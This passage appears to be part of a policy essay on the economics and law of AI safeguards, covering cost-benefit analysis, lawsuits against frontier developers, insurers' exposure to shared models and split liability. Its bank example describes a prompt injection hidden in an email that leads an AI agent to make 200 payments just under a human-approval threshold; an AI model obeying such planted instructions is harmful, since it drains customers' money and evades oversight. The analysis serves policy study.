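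The economist Charles Jones made a similar calculation for the whole economy in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At NHTSA's value of life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $119,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. Jones concluded that spending at least 1 percent of national output a year (about $300 billion in the United States) could be justified, even without counting future generations. But his conclusion depends on assumptions about how large the risk is and how much spending would reduce it, and nobody has measured either.

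The benefit of an AI rule also depends on the other safeguards in place. If a rule requires a monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful actions in tests, but only 30 percent of those that developers' existing filters miss, the rule provides a third of the benefit that the test score suggests.

Part of the value of a law requiring safeguards that AI developers already use voluntarily is that it stops them from weakening those safeguards later. A developer can weaken a filter for every customer in a day, whereas a carmaker rarely removes cameras from cars it has sold. An analyst should count this value when estimating the law's benefit, even though the reasoning that lowered NHTSA's estimate for backup cameras would imply that the law has almost none.

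Supporters of mandatory analysis argue that these difficulties make it more necessary, because officials would otherwise act on whichever scenario frightened them most. Regulation can also do harm by delaying a useful medical system or by burdening small companies more than large ones. Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of avoiding all serious risks gives no guidance when both acting and waiting carry such risks.

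The case for precaution is that good evidence may come only after a disaster. The Code applies this reasoning to systemic risks that cannot be fully assessed with the available data. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof favours inaction when companies control much of the evidence. They want the first rules to produce information.

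How much analysis a rule needs should depend on its cost and whether officials can reverse it. When the Code's safety chapter was drafted, it was expected to cover 5 to 15 developers. If 15 developers each spent $10 million a year on reporting incidents and testing their safeguards in combination, the annual total of $150 million would equal the official value of about 13 lives. A break-even calculation is enough for a rule of that size, particularly since the rule would supply data for later decisions. A year-long halt to development would cost far more, so officials should have to estimate both what people would lose and what they would gain.

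### Suing before and after harm

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

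That law is useful to the plaintiffs because it lets a court forbid a practice, whereas most injury suits seek money for past harm. But a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. The companies can reply that California chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier development rather than forbid it. The leaders' warnings show that they knew of a danger, but don't identify which practice a judge should stop. A court therefore seems unlikely to halt all five companies' frontier work, although it could order something narrower.

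A suit over actual harm is more conventional. The victim of a break-in can argue that the developer was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Evidence that the developer knew of a gap helps the plaintiff, because it shows that the developer could foresee the harm. Companies therefore have a reason not to write down their gaps or share them, as when eleven trailer makers agreed to keep their underride material confidential. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not bind an American jury.

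Following the rules may not protect a developer from liability either. Trailer makers can lose in court even when they meet every federal standard, and the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable law in place. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not negligence. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a company whose systems an AI agent broke into would need another legal basis for a claim.

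Liability works poorly for the largest harms, because a developer cannot pay more than it owns. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a small accident came close to being a disaster too big for anyone to compensate. Developers would then pay for near misses, which incident reporting often leaves out. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen, and cost-benefit analysts have the same problem.

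### Why insurers worry about shared models

Insurers could help enforce safeguards by refusing cover or charging more when safeguards are weak. But in November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them offer policies that exclude harm from AI. Insurers are cautious in large part because failures can happen together.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and an error affects them all at once, the insurer still expects to pay an average of $10 million a year, but it will owe $1 billion in one year out of 100. It could charge the same average premium in both cases, but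 would need about fifty times as much money available in the second.

An insurer that wanted to cover AI would have to ask which customers rely on the same model, filter or cloud service. The answers would show where a single failure could affect many customers, a record that no AI regulator is known to keep. Insurers with money at stake will also pay for tests, as they do through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). But insurers pay for crashes whether or not they understand them, while they can still exclude AI harm from coverage and leave their customers with the losses.

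Governments can make insurance compulsory. Since 1957 US law has combined private insurance for nuclear reactors with a limit on what the industry must pay after an accident. The limit made reactors insurable, but it also means that operators don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Lawmakers creating a similar scheme for AI would have to set the limit with almost no record of losses.

### When three companies each supply one safeguard

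A hypothetical bank uses an AI agent to answer customers' email and make small payments. The developer has trained the agent's model to refuse suspicious instructions, and the bank filters incoming messages with another model. A software firm supplies the payment tool, which requires a person to approve any payment above $1,000. An attacker hides instructions in an email that neither model recognises as an attack, and the agent makes 200 payments of $900, losing the bank's customers $180,000. Each company can argue that its safeguard worked as specified.

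The AI Act divides duties among the companies involved. The Code covers the developer's model and calls for the developer to consider the systems around it only as far as it can reasonably foresee them. A business that uses someone else's AI system takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or puts another system to a high-risk use. An ordinary email agent may not count as high-risk, and the firm that made the payment tool may have no duties under the Act.

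Incident reports can also be split. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes serious incidents with high-risk systems from those with general-purpose models that have systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities, while developers of the models report to the AI Office. If an accident involved both a high-risk system and one of these models, each company could accurately report its own part, and someone would have to read both reports to see what they had in common.

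Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would answer to federal rules, and the businesses that use their models would answer largely to state ones. The act would also add outside organisations to vouch for a developer's framework. An earlier draft shielded those organisations from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, so one that overlooked a shared weakness might have paid no damages.

Courts have more experience with divided blame. In California, a company that is partly at fault for an injury may have to pay all of the victim's financial losses, but only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. It can then try to recover money from the others at fault. The EU's new directive also lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of several liable companies. These rules protect the victim, but they settle who pays only after the harm, so each company may beforehand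 expect the others to pay or to catch the problem. This can happen even between two expert companies, as when neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's hacking tests.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For the payments, the bank is probably that party. It chose the three safeguards, it can test the assembled system by attacking it, and it could have limited total payments per day as well as each single payment. But it cannot inspect the model's training, and it may not know that its filter and its agent are versions of the same model.

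A workable division of responsibility would require the bank to test the agent and filter together, and its suppliers to disclose known weaknesses and what their products rely on. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Suppliers of tools and components must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. Extending that rule to agents that can spend money or enter other systems would cover the bank. The developer would also have to announce model changes in advance, because an update can alter which attacks get past both the agent and the filter, and the bank would need time to repeat its tests.
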